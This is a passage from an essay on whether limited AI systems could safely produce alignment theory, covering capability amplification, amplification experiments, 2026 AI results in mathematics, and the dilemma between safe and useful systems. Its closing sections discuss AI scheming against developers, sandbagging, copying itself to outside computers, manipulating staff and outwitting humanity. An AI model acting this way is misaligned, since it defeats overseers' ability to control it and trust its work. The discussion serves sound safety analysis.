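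Commenters on Yudkowsky's critique discussed that problem. A sceptic of the proposal found it plausible that 100,000 scientists who work for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist who works for a year, although this would take about 1,900 years of work to replace one. The sceptic doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week. Someone who needs a day or two to learn what the others have found can still add to it in a week, but not in ten minutes. Another commenter worried that in hard scientific problems, catching up might take even the whole week.

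Each copy could work longer, but Yudkowsky reports that Christiano's training method needs many examples of complete working sessions, and that there wouldn't be enough of them if each session lasted a month. Short sessions also give people less to check at a time. Nobody has shown that one session length can suit both training and theoretical research.

### Whether good intentions survive the process

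Yudkowsky also argues that if no copy understands what the group is doing, the copies' good intentions may have no effect on it. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but produces Chinese replies by following written rules. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside can't make it order the food they would like. Likewise, well-meaning people who don't understand Hessian-free optimisation can't tell whether their group is using it for good or for evil. Yudkowsky calls such a group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He fears that its members would be like "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine" (a very simple model of a computer).

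This can go wrong in ordinary ways. In an example from the FAQ, the operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue, and one group of assistants proposes raising the number of views. Another group takes on that goal without knowing its purpose, and reaches it by counting every view three times.

Christiano agrees that a system made of aligned parts isn't automatically aligned, but argues that misalignment comes from particular pressures that push a system towards the wrong thing. He wants to build weak agents that aren't subject to such pressures, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He concedes that aligned agents could together carry out a search for something harmful, in which case "we're back to square one". He thinks the disagreement is mainly about how far people can break thinking into parts, and hopes to settle it with experiments.

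His reply answers the charge as a point of logic, but it leaves the hard part to the method of combining the agents. A commenter on the critique described one way that method could fail. If the copies can't reproduce a flash of insight, they could generate huge numbers of ideas and pick the one that looks best. But a search that large might turn up an idea that fools the copies judging it. The commenter thought this might be fine if the copies could also split up the work of judging ideas securely.

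Another commenter observed that companies regularly do things no single employee could, and usually end up only moderately misaligned, partly because the executives roughly understand the whole plan. If that is the reason, amplification is safest when some copy can understand the result, even though no copy could have produced it alone. In the two hard cases, no copy has time to learn even the mathematics the result depends on.

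### Splitting up the problem of trust in successors

Trust in successors is a useful test problem for capability amplification because parts of it have already been stated precisely. The problem is how a parent program can approve a successor that acts on proofs, when Löb's theorem implies that the parent has no general justification for relying on proofs it hasn't seen. Suppose each copy of the limited AI system is a competent mathematician with one day to work, and all the copies share a library of notes.

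Checking a proof splits well, because one copy can check a single lemma and take the earlier ones as given while other copies check those. Testing a proposed solution also splits well if it is stated precisely. One copy can check whether the solution lets the parent approve a successor that uses an equally strong formal system. Another can check whether it leads to the procrastination paradox, where an agent puts off acting forever. A third can try the notebook test, where an agent has to trust a result that it proved last week. The copies can work independently, and a failed test gives an example of how the solution fails. Hard tests can often be split into lemmas too.

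The work of producing proposals can be only partly divided into small steps. The FAQ suggests dividing work on a maths problem into finding possible approaches and trying each one. Finding approaches is divided further into questions such as whether some feature of the problem looks familiar. This would probably yield many variations on existing solutions. It is less clear that it would yield a new idea of what trust should mean, since the copies would be comparing the problem with things they already know.

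Choosing the right definition is the hardest part of the work to split into small steps. The researchers at MIRI's summer workshop got stuck on it because they couldn't say what still bothered them about their formal solutions. A copy who inherits their notes gets the solutions and the tests but may not share the dissatisfaction, because nobody managed to write it down properly. The researchers also had to repair a test that turned out to be exploitable, and somebody has to keep the purpose of the whole project in mind to do that.

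Demski and colleagues' theorem about agents that choose a whole policy at once shows the same thing. A tree of copies could check the proof line by line and correctly approve it. But to see that the theorem avoids the hard part of the problem, people have to compare it with the original question.

That comparison doesn't take long, because a mathematician can learn the question, Löb's theorem and the short proof in well under a day. So the copy at the top of the tree could do what the copies lower down can't, and in this respect the problem is easier than the one with the relativity textbook. If the missing definition is like Shannon's description of an ideal chess player, which is short once somebody has thought of it, a copy with one day might well recognise it. But if the definition depends on a new branch of mathematics that takes months to learn, the copy would face the same difficulty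 as with the textbook.

### What happened when people tried it

Christiano hoped experiments would settle the matter, but they have been slow to do so. In the comments on Yudkowsky's critique, the defender of Christiano's proposal expected that within a year or two there would be good demonstrations that people could learn to break up tasks like designing Hessian-free optimisation. When someone asked two years later whether these had appeared, the defender didn't think so, and described the progress as reasonable but much slower than hoped.

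The loop had already worked on simple problems. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues tested it on five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. In another task, the system is given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and must work out where a given item ends up after some number of shuffles. The question of where an item is after 20 shuffles can be split into where it is after 10 and where an item in that place will be after 10 more. The system learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Direct training took tens of millions of correct examples from outside, whereas the loop needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to break up a question.

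This is good evidence that the loop can keep improving without anyone supplying the final answers. But it doesn't show whether people can break up hard problems, because a short program that already contained a method for every task took the person's place. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Ben Goldhaber tried the human part in late 2018, with input from Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up thinking. He had 103 volunteers write programs in relay to solve mathematical puzzles that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each person worked for ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to someone new. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours in total and solved four. The longest chain had 41 people and failed, probably because of a one-line mistake in the code that nobody found. The volunteers had little practice and many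 of the chains were short, so this wasn't a fair comparison with working alone, but it does show how a small error can survive when everyone is busy catching up.

Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument by looking at separate pieces of it. An expert read a whole film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and with quotations, and another expert chose quotations that cast doubt on it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold.

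Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 such arguments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, with an accuracy of 55%. Accuracy rose to 65% when judges saw the claim with quotations, and to 69% when the argument also had smaller claims in between. But Ought tuned the rule for combining judges' estimates after seeing the results, and separately for each type of argument, so these figures are probably too high. They also don't show whether the smaller claims helped.

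Under one way of combining the estimates, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they overlooked that key evidence was missing. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The evidence showed that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reason was the film's artistic treatment of history. At least four people judged each step, but extra judges help little when most people overlook the same gap.

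Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used real language models on a much longer task. They trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the book. Collecting the same kind of training data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

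They tested the models on 40 popular books from 2020 and asked people who had read them to rate the summaries out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a six, as did some human summaries, but the model's average score was much lower than people's. Summaries of whole books scored lower than the output of any single step because mistakes in the early steps carried through to the end.

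Some mistakes came from how the work was divided. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes it clear that the request was for a dance. Later models can read a whole novel at once, so they need not make this mistake. Wu and colleagues also describe a problem that could persist in longer tasks. A theme may consist of many small hints, each too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme never reaches the summary of the whole book. Theoretical research could have a similar problem if the clue to a better definition is a slight oddity in each of fifty failed attempts.

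More recent work shows that teams of models can be extremely reliable when somebody has already divided up the task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually failed with more than five or six disks.

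Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call and sampled answers until one was a fixed number of votes, k, ahead of any other. They also threw out answers with signs of trouble, such as the wrong format, partly because these might point to errors that several calls share. If the right answer comes up with probability p and there is just one rival, then the right answer wins the vote with probability

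pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p at 99% and k at 4, this formula gives about a 99% chance of getting all million or so moves right. In the experiment, their system made no errors, and they found that fairly small models were good enough.

If a shared misconception means the right answer comes up only 40% of the time, then by the same formula a vote with k at 4 picks it only about 16% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. Meyerson and colleagues therefore require steps small enough that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

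They also assume that the steps are defined in advance, and treat finding a good decomposition as a separate open problem. People have long known the best way to solve the Towers of Hanoi. The result therefore removes much of the worry about careless errors in large trees, at least for steps this simple, but it doesn't show that a group of copies could work out which steps lead to a theory nobody has yet.

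## What AI systems have done so far in mathematics and alignment theory

In 2026, AI systems began to solve open problems in mathematics that specialists had worked on for years. Few of these results came from anything like Christiano's scheme. OpenAI says nearly every paper in its largest release came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. So the best evidence on whether AI systems can produce new theory now comes from capable models working alone for a few hours rather than from large groups of weak ones.

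Theorists make progress in agent foundations by proving precise statements, finding the right definitions, or applying a theory to real systems. Almost all of the new evidence about what AI systems can do is about proofs.

### From known answers to open problems

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, keeps a collection of unpublished mathematics problems called FrontierMath, the hardest part of which is Tier 4. In an early result reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%). Another run also solved six, and the two runs together solved eight. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the company's new flagship model.

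OpenAI had an unusual advantage, because it funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier test, along with their solutions. Still, a rise from 13% to 98% in about a year is hard to explain without a real improvement. Tier 4 can't test whether a model can find something new, because somebody already knew the answer to every problem.

Open problems are a better test of that, provided they really are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The model had found published solutions that Bloom had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. The mathematician Terence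 Tao thought that such literature searches were the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

Seven months later, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. This time Bloom helped verify the paper. When OpenAI announced ten more results in August 2026, he called them "big news" and rated them above the May result, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proofs could still be correct, but they relied more on recent work than OpenAI had suggested.

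### A test with a fixed budget

Announcements like these don't show how often AI systems succeed. In a 2026 lecture, Tao complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose what they spent. It is also unclear how much mathematicians guided the models, or how much of a solution was already in the literature.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tried to address these complaints. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He thought each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. A model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 for computation, 72 hours of working time and no human help. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It had no internet access, but it could search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

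Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra's prices weren't yet known, and the ones they assumed were too low, so each of its failed attempts cost more than $500, which was more than they had intended to spend.

One of Astra's two successes is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Suppose you can take any n points of a graph, delete at most f(n) of the lines between them, and then colour those points with two colours so that no remaining line joins points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole graph might still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f(n) grew. Astra proved that if f(n) grows slowly enough, the whole graph never needs more than three colours. The attempt took 15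 hours and cost $218.

Astra also disproved a 1931 conjecture that is probably the oldest open one on Erdős's list, but this result didn't count towards its score because it cost $405. The conjecture is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, since its members give 16 different totals. So does {3, 5, 6, 7}, and its largest member is only 7. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 22%. Astra showed that it can be as close to zero as you like, so no fixed fraction works.

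Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the set-up, which brought the number of conjectures Astra had resolved to five. Astra resolved the graph problem six times out of six and another problem four times out of four. But 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

So once Astra had failed at a problem, trying again usually didn't help. Newer models seem to have helped more. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, and OpenAI had solved many of these with a later model. Twelve of the 17 were problems that Astra hadn't solved in the original study. Astra had tried all but seven of its unsolved problems more than once, so it must have failed repeatedly on at least five of the twelve.

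This matters for the argument about limited systems, which appeals partly because many weak attempts might do the work of a stronger mind. Adamczewski and Bloom's set-up also allowed a model to pass parts of its work to subagents, which are helpers that it starts itself. They mention that in an earlier test on different conjectures, neither this set-up nor access to the literature made any difference to accuracy. This is only weak evidence against capability amplification, because Christiano's scheme also trains a new model after each round of teamwork. But it doesn't support the idea that present models can get much further in mathematics just by dividing up the work.

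The Erdős problems are also much harder than most of what a theorist would want to delegate. The First Proof project used ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' own research, and for which they had short, unpublished proofs. In the project's second round, four AI systems attempted the problems, and expert referees assessed the proofs by journal standards without knowing where each one came from. At least one system got a passing grade on seven of the ten. This result is more relevant to everyday theoretical work, where someone knows roughly what they need and wants a lemma proved quickly.

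### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of related results. They came from an unreleased model that the company began training on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most intensive consumer service.

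International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate answers to hard problems. It also lists a claimed major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Another paper is about multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers. With the best previous method, doubling the side length of very large matrices multiplied the work by about 5.2, and the new paper claims to reduce this to about 4.8.

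*New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, collects early reactions. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich thought a person who proved the result about the Riemann hypothesis would have won a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, "no questions asked". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof of the unique games conjecture for as long as he had known her. These reactions show that the problems are important, but they came too soon to be much evidence about whether the proofs are right.

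OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one of them invalidated its argument and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some to repair proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

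None of the withdrawn papers had a Lean proof, according to thezvi. About 42% of the main results in the collection have one. If each group contains one main result, one model has produced about 156 new results with Lean proofs, although a formal proof doesn't establish that a result is interesting.

Mathematicians have been slower to judge the rest. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the writing was so poor that he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than OpenAI's earlier papers did. According to Infobae, a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't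 understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. He expects the community to need time to accept the results. His sample is small, but it suggests that many of the results, even if correct, may not matter much to the people best placed to use them.

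Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give the model's success rate, because a group of results isn't the same thing as a problem and OpenAI published only the results that it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. He thinks people should treat the claim about single prompts as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI didn't publish its prompts, so outsiders can't check how much help the prompts gave the model. The Erdős test is a better guide to how often a model succeeds under known conditions, although the October release is better evidence of how much the newest model can do when it succeeds.

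### Who chooses the question

A system could be excellent at all this and still be poor at finding definitions. In the Erdős test, the checker accepts a proof only if its statement is identical to the one Bloom approved, so a model would get no credit for thinking of a better question. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the test measures the ability to solve problems, "not to find them". They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds in his own work that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them".

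People had also made some of the problems more precise before the test began. Where Erdős had left a question vague, Bloom picked the version he thought best captured its spirit. In one case the existing formal statement required a number instead of a proof, so he and Adamczewski replaced it with three conjectures, one for each possible answer.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier experiment that shows how much can depend on such choices. Other researchers ran a proof-finding agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. One problem involved the "density" of a set, a measure of how much of the whole numbers the set takes up. Mathematicians use several definitions of density, and Erdős hadn't made clear which one he meant. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and the question is still open under a third. A computer can check both proofs,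 but somebody has to decide which definition Erdős meant, or should have meant, before anyone can tell whether the agent has solved his problem.

In agent foundations, this sort of uncertainty affects the central concepts. If a model proved that an agent trusts its successor under some definition of trust, theorists would still have to ask whether that was the kind of trust they wanted. They already have to ask this about Demski and colleagues' theorem on agents that never prefer to rewrite themselves.

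Strength at proofs is still relevant to definitions, though, because proving a hard conjecture from a one-line statement requires finding useful ideas on the way. Erdős's conjecture about different totals doesn't mention matrices, but Astra disproved it by constructing a sequence of matrices with special properties. So Litt's point partly favours the models, since a system that proves hard theorems must be able to find at least some of the lemmas it needs.

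A model trying to prove a conjecture has a fixed target. Useful intermediate ideas eventually lead to a finished proof, and the model can drop the ones that don't. The researchers at MIRI's workshop had no such target when they tried to say what was wrong with their formal solutions. A model in their position might produce a hundred definitions with proofs attached, but it couldn't tell from the proofs which definition to keep.

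Even after a proof is finished, people may have to find the clearest way to think about the result. To understand Astra's matrices, Bloom reinterpreted the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found that more natural. Computers had already checked the proof, so his version didn't make it more certain. But explanations that help people think are much of what they want from agent foundations, where theorems are usually meant to help people reason about systems that nobody has built yet.

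OpenAI's newest model may already generate some of its own questions. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of certain questions in the October release, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had generated these questions itself. OpenAI didn't reply when a magazine asked about this, according to Infobae.

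If they are right, this is the most direct evidence so far that a model can do more than answer questions people have posed. It would still fall well short of what agent foundations needs. A system free to choose its questions can choose ones it can answer, and a new answer to an unimportant question may be easy to find. Experts would have to judge whether the questions were worth asking, separately from the proofs. thezvi concedes that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures, but suggests that this may not take much longer.

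Researchers could test the ability to find definitions more directly with a version of Carlsmith's string theory experiment. They could train a model on data that leaves out a recent definition experts now consider indispensable, give it the earlier failed attempts and the experts' complaints about them, and see whether it arrives at that definition or one just as good. This would show more about the model's prospects in agent foundations than having it prove another hundred theorems. However, the test requires a definition that experts already agree on, and those may be easier to find.

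In the meantime, theorists can use models that answer stated questions to test their own definitions. If a theorist writes down an exact condition that an agent must meet before it may trust its successor, a model might find an obviously dangerous agent that meets the condition, or prove that no agent can meet it. Two of Astra's five results went against what Erdős had expected, and one of those two conjectures had stood for 95 years. With help of this quality, a theorist could throw out bad definitions much sooner. That fits the mild claim that AI systems will make human theorists faster, though the theorists would still have to think of the next definition.

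### Inside agent foundations

Evidence from agent foundations is sparse and informal. One group of theorists tries to delegate something to a language model about once a day. In 2026 they found the models most useful as a better search engine, for finding known facts relevant to their problem. Occasionally a model combines a few such facts into a proof that is technically dense but conceptually simple. They found the models almost always useless for anything novel, since the models would string together relevant-sounding words that made no sense.

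Somebody asked them whether Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then new, were any different. They were still testing both, and could only say yet that they thought these models were better at what earlier ones already did fairly well. The person who asked saw no significant difference, though he admitted he had become lazy about testing such things.

These are a few people's opinions about their own work, without controls or scores, and they concern models older than Astra. The theorists had a low opinion of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also scored zero on the Erdős test, so the evidence of its weakness isn't limited to their field.

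The theorists' description is close to what Tao said about mathematics in October 2025, when he thought AI was most useful for saving time on tasks such as literature searches. Within a year, AI systems were solving problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. The same could happen in agent foundations, and the theorists' experience will probably go out of date quickly. But developers can measure progress at proving theorems fairly easily, since a formal proof is either valid or not. It is much less clear how they would measure progress at choosing definitions. If models improve mainly at what developers can measure, the gap between their mathematical and philosophical abilities could widen before it closes.

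A few theorists have started to credit AI systems with part of their results. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, a LessWrong post from October 2026, studies agents that don't trust their later selves. The author wrote it in the MATS research programme, with the AI researcher Richard Ngo as mentor, and notes that the mathematics had "substantial AI assistance".

The subject is close to the problem of trust in successors. An agent may want the same things today and tomorrow, and still doubt that tomorrow's self will carry out a threat that would hurt both the agent and its opponent. If the agent can't rely on its later self, its opponent has no reason to take the threat seriously. The post models this with multi-stage games. A standard check in game theory is whether a player could gain by departing from a strategy at just one point. The author varies this check to define new kinds of equilibrium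 (stable combinations of strategies) in which an agent can get stuck with a bad result because its present and later selves fail to coordinate.

The author also describes being confused about what it should mean for such a player to be coherent, and offers only a tentative definition. AI gave a lot of help with the mathematics, but the main concept was still unsettled at the end of the project. This is only one post, and it doesn't show that the AI contributed nothing to the definitions. Still, it is roughly what one would expect if present models speed up formal work more than conceptual work.

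There is even less evidence about applying theory to real systems. The same theorists who find language models useless for novel ideas say that coding agents have sped up their programming dramatically. The agents can quickly write simple experiments that usually test more or less what the theorists asked for. Such experiments could help researchers check whether a theoretical idea describes anything in a real neural network. The theorists still don't want to leave their research code to the agents, whose taste they consider mediocre.

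A new theorem can also be far from practical use. OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication describes what happens as matrices become extremely large, and according to thezvi, nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. Computer scientists know what "faster" means and can measure it by timing a program, but before anyone could apply a theory of trust to a neural network, they would have to decide which features of the network count as its beliefs and goals.

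## Whether a system strong enough to do the theory can be safe

The models that now settle open conjectures are much stronger than the weak assistants Christiano planned to start from. Their success makes it more believable that AI systems can produce new theory, but harder to argue that they can do it safely.

How hard it is to build a safe system that can do the theory depends on the kind of system people have in mind. "Safe and limited" could describe a program that only writes formal proofs, a system that has learned a lot of science and nothing about people, a system that copies human reasoning, or a general system that isn't superhuman. These systems would depend on different things for their safety, and they could do different parts of the work on trust in successors.

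### Four meanings of "safe and limited"

A formal theorem prover searches for a proof of a precise statement written in a language such as Lean. Nobody has to trust the prover, because a separate checker rejects a faulty proof whatever produced it. The prover's safety depends on that fixed checker, and on the prover being unable to affect the world except by submitting proofs.

If a theorist wrote down an exact condition for trusting a successor, a prover could help test that condition, but the prover couldn't supply it. A valid proof guarantees only that the theorem holds. If a very capable general model found the proof while connected to the internet, the proof is no evidence that the model did nothing else while searching for it.

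In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, described a broader kind of limited system called STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train it only on abstract problems in these subjects, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to check that it is modelling nothing else. Its safety would come mostly from lacking a detailed model of human behaviour, which should make it much less able to trick people.

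Hubinger doesn't think ignorance is enough. He expects that, in the limit, the systems that do best at these problems would have goals that put them at odds with people. Also, a system that considers only the permitted problems might build another system that considers other things. The parent program has a similar difficulty, because the developers' checks on one system may not hold for the next. Hubinger suggests preventing the system from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal. Failing that, developers could make any such search short-sighted, so that the system picks each answer by a fixed standard and ignores its consequences.

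He says that STEM AI, unlike the other ten proposals, "can't be used to do alignment work". Its safety depends on it not thinking about people, and aligning an AI system with people requires thinking about them. This seems too strong for agent foundations. The successor problem involves two programs and a formal system, and developers could state both it and Löb's theorem without mentioning people. A STEM AI could then look for proofs and perhaps even propose definitions.

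But the problem is still about agents. One reason Hubinger gives for leaving people out is that a system that models agents, such as humans, is more likely to become agent-like itself. A system that works on programs that rewrite themselves and decide whom to trust would lose some of that protection. Somebody also has to judge whether a proposed definition addresses the original worry, and a system that has never learned what people worry about is poorly equipped to do that.

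Hubinger also fears that STEM AI could make things worse, because the technology it produced might make advanced AI easier to build without making it any more likely to be aligned. Developers might reduce this risk by using the system for work that helps alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). He is unsure how much this would help.

Carlsmith points out that developers would also have to train models very differently to get the full benefit of STEM AI. They now train leading models on internet text, which covers psychology, game theory, computer security and the debate about alignment itself. He agrees that alignment research involves more dangerous subjects than narrower kinds of science. But since the training data will include those subjects anyway, he thinks the extra risk of using the models for alignment research is worth taking.

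A system that imitates a person gets its safety from that person. Developers train it to do what a careful, well-meaning researcher would do, or to take only steps such a researcher would approve. In principle, it could do as much of the work on the successor problem as the researcher could, including the search for a definition. How accurate the imitation must be is a separate and large question.

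The remaining possibility is a general system no more capable than a good human researcher, which could attempt the whole problem. Nothing in its design makes it safe, so its safety depends on whether people can notice what it does, stop it and repair any damage. Human-level ability is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because developers can run thousands of copies at once, and each may work much faster than a person.

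### The dilemma

Critics of delegation argue that no system is both safe enough to use and strong enough to help. Their argument needs three premises:

1. A system that is safe only because it is weak can't do the theory that matters.
2. A system that can do that theory is able to do catastrophic harm.
3. People can't make such a system safe in any other way unless they already have the theory.

Therefore people can't safely use AI systems to get the theory. Critics don't always state the last premise, but the argument fails without it, since people could safely use a very capable system that reliably did what they intended. That premise also links the dilemma to the charge that the plan is circular.

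Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that the first developers of powerful AI will need a system that can do something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, and that no system weak enough to be harmless could do it. A sponge does nothing dangerous, he wrote, but it won't stop another company from building such an AI six months later. He would accept a powerful system without proof that it is safe, provided it had less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people.

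This version doesn't apply neatly to theory. A correct account of trust in successors wouldn't stop a rival company, so a system could produce one without being able to do anything drastic. Yudkowsky could reply that such a system would be safe but wouldn't help enough. That objection is about whether the theory would be useful enough in time, and it leaves open whether a system could safely produce it.

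Joe Rogero, who writes for MIRI, applied the dilemma to alignment research in an October 2025 post called *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*. The post is part of *Against Muddling Through*, a series criticising plans in which AI systems do most of the alignment work.

Rogero argues that human instructions are full of conflicts and trade-offs, and that a system that stopped to ask about each one would get nothing done. A useful system must therefore be good at understanding and reconciling competing aims. If it did alignment research, it would also spend the equivalent of years studying the motives of AI systems, and Rogero concludes that it would almost certainly notice that its own motives differ from what people want. He allows that there might be some level of ability at which systems could solve alignment but couldn't defeat humanity or build a successor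 that could. But he thinks this range is too narrow for people to hit reliably, and that companies in a race would go straight past it. In another post in the series, he gives a probability of about 70% that any amount of thinking sufficient to solve alignment is also sufficient to outwit humanity.

The argument assumes that the system starts with the wrong motives. A researcher whose scenario Rogero was criticising asked why. Rogero answered that if people could build a powerful system without misaligned goals, they wouldn't need its help with alignment. The researcher replied that the system wouldn't have to share all human values, only to pursue its developers' intended aims reliably while doing safety research. He thought that people might achieve this in a system slightly better than the top experts, even if they couldn't yet do so in a superintelligence.

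This looks like the main crux. Rogero suspects that thoroughly aligning even a weak system takes such a deep understanding of minds that most of it would carry over to superintelligence. If so, aligning a weaker system to do the research would be little easier than aligning a superintelligence. But a system can be reliable enough for a particular job without anyone understanding minds in general, just as employers can rely on their staff without such an understanding. Alignment research may not be that sort of job, because it gives a system unusual opportunities to influence its successors.

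Another reader of Rogero's post defended the claim that safe systems are too weak to help. He compared alignment to an excavation that may have bedrock under the sand. He thought AI systems might solve a great many small problems but never answer the deeper questions about agency and decision theory. If he is right, limited systems help least with agent foundations. But he gave no way to tell in advance which problems are too deep for AI systems, and several mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades were solved in 2026.

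### Goals, access and uneven abilities

How dangerous a system is depends on its goals and its access as well as its capabilities. Carlsmith argues that a system would scheme against its developers only if it made plans and acted on them, understood its own situation, and had long-term goals. He thinks a system can have some of these features without the others. Alignment research has a long-term goal, but a system could contribute to it by working on short tasks, with no goal beyond each one. He also doubts that a system needs to know much about its own situation to research, say, how to read the internal workings of other models.

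In research on when a system can trust its successors, a task might be to find, in an afternoon, a counterexample to one proposed condition for trust. A system could do that without having any goal for how the answer is used. Finding the right condition is harder to do this way, because a researcher has to keep the project's purpose in mind through months of failed attempts. A system that did the same would have something closer to a long-term goal. Dividing the search into short tasks would lead back to the unsolved part of capability amplification.

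Developers can also limit what a system has access to. Carlsmith considers whether they could get good research even from a system that was scheming. They would need ways to check its work that would work despite deliberate sabotage, and ways to stop it from sandbagging, or holding back good work. They would also have to prevent it from doing other dangerous things, such as copying itself to outside computers or manipulating the staff.

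He says this idea "should scare us", and that developers in this position should first look for another plan. If they go ahead, they should continue only until they have enough research to rule out scheming in later systems. He is more hopeful about getting experimental and formal work this way, but even there the usual checks have mostly been used to catch honest mistakes, and reviewers in physics or biology have seldom faced authors who were trying to ruin the field.

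An AI's abilities can also be uneven. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess but was no use for anything else. In one online exchange about narrow systems, a sceptic expected that any AI able to design working nanotechnology would also be far better than people at hacking, and able to model its operators and plan around them. The other person replied that this assumes the system learns all those skills at the same time. Developers might build a system that is superhuman at one task and no better than a person at the dangerous ones.

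Yudkowsky doubts that developers can separate abilities so cleanly. He wrote that nobody could build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because whatever works for red cars works for blue ones too. The comparison is convincing for skills that use the same methods. Proving a theorem and breaking into a computer both require a long search of a system of exact rules for a sequence of steps that works, but persuading an employee to open a door doesn't. It therefore seems easier to imagine a great prover that is poor at manipulation than one that would be poor at hacking if someone gave it the chance.

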